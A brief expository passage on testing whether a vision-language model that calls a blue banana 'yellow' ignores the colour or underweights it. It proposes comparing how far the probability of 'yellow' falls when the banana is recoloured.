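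A model that calls a blue banana yellow may have failed to use the colour, or may have used it but given it too little weight. Models usually name the colour of a recoloured object correctly, so their later steps can use such information. None of these studies reports how much the blue picture lowers the probability of "yellow" when the model gives that answer. Genpei Zhang's measure could be adapted to test this by recolouring the banana instead of blurring it. If "yellow" has a probability of 98% for the ordinary banana and 97% for the blue one, the model has failed to use the colour. If the probability falls from 98% to 55%, the model has used the colour but given it too little weight.
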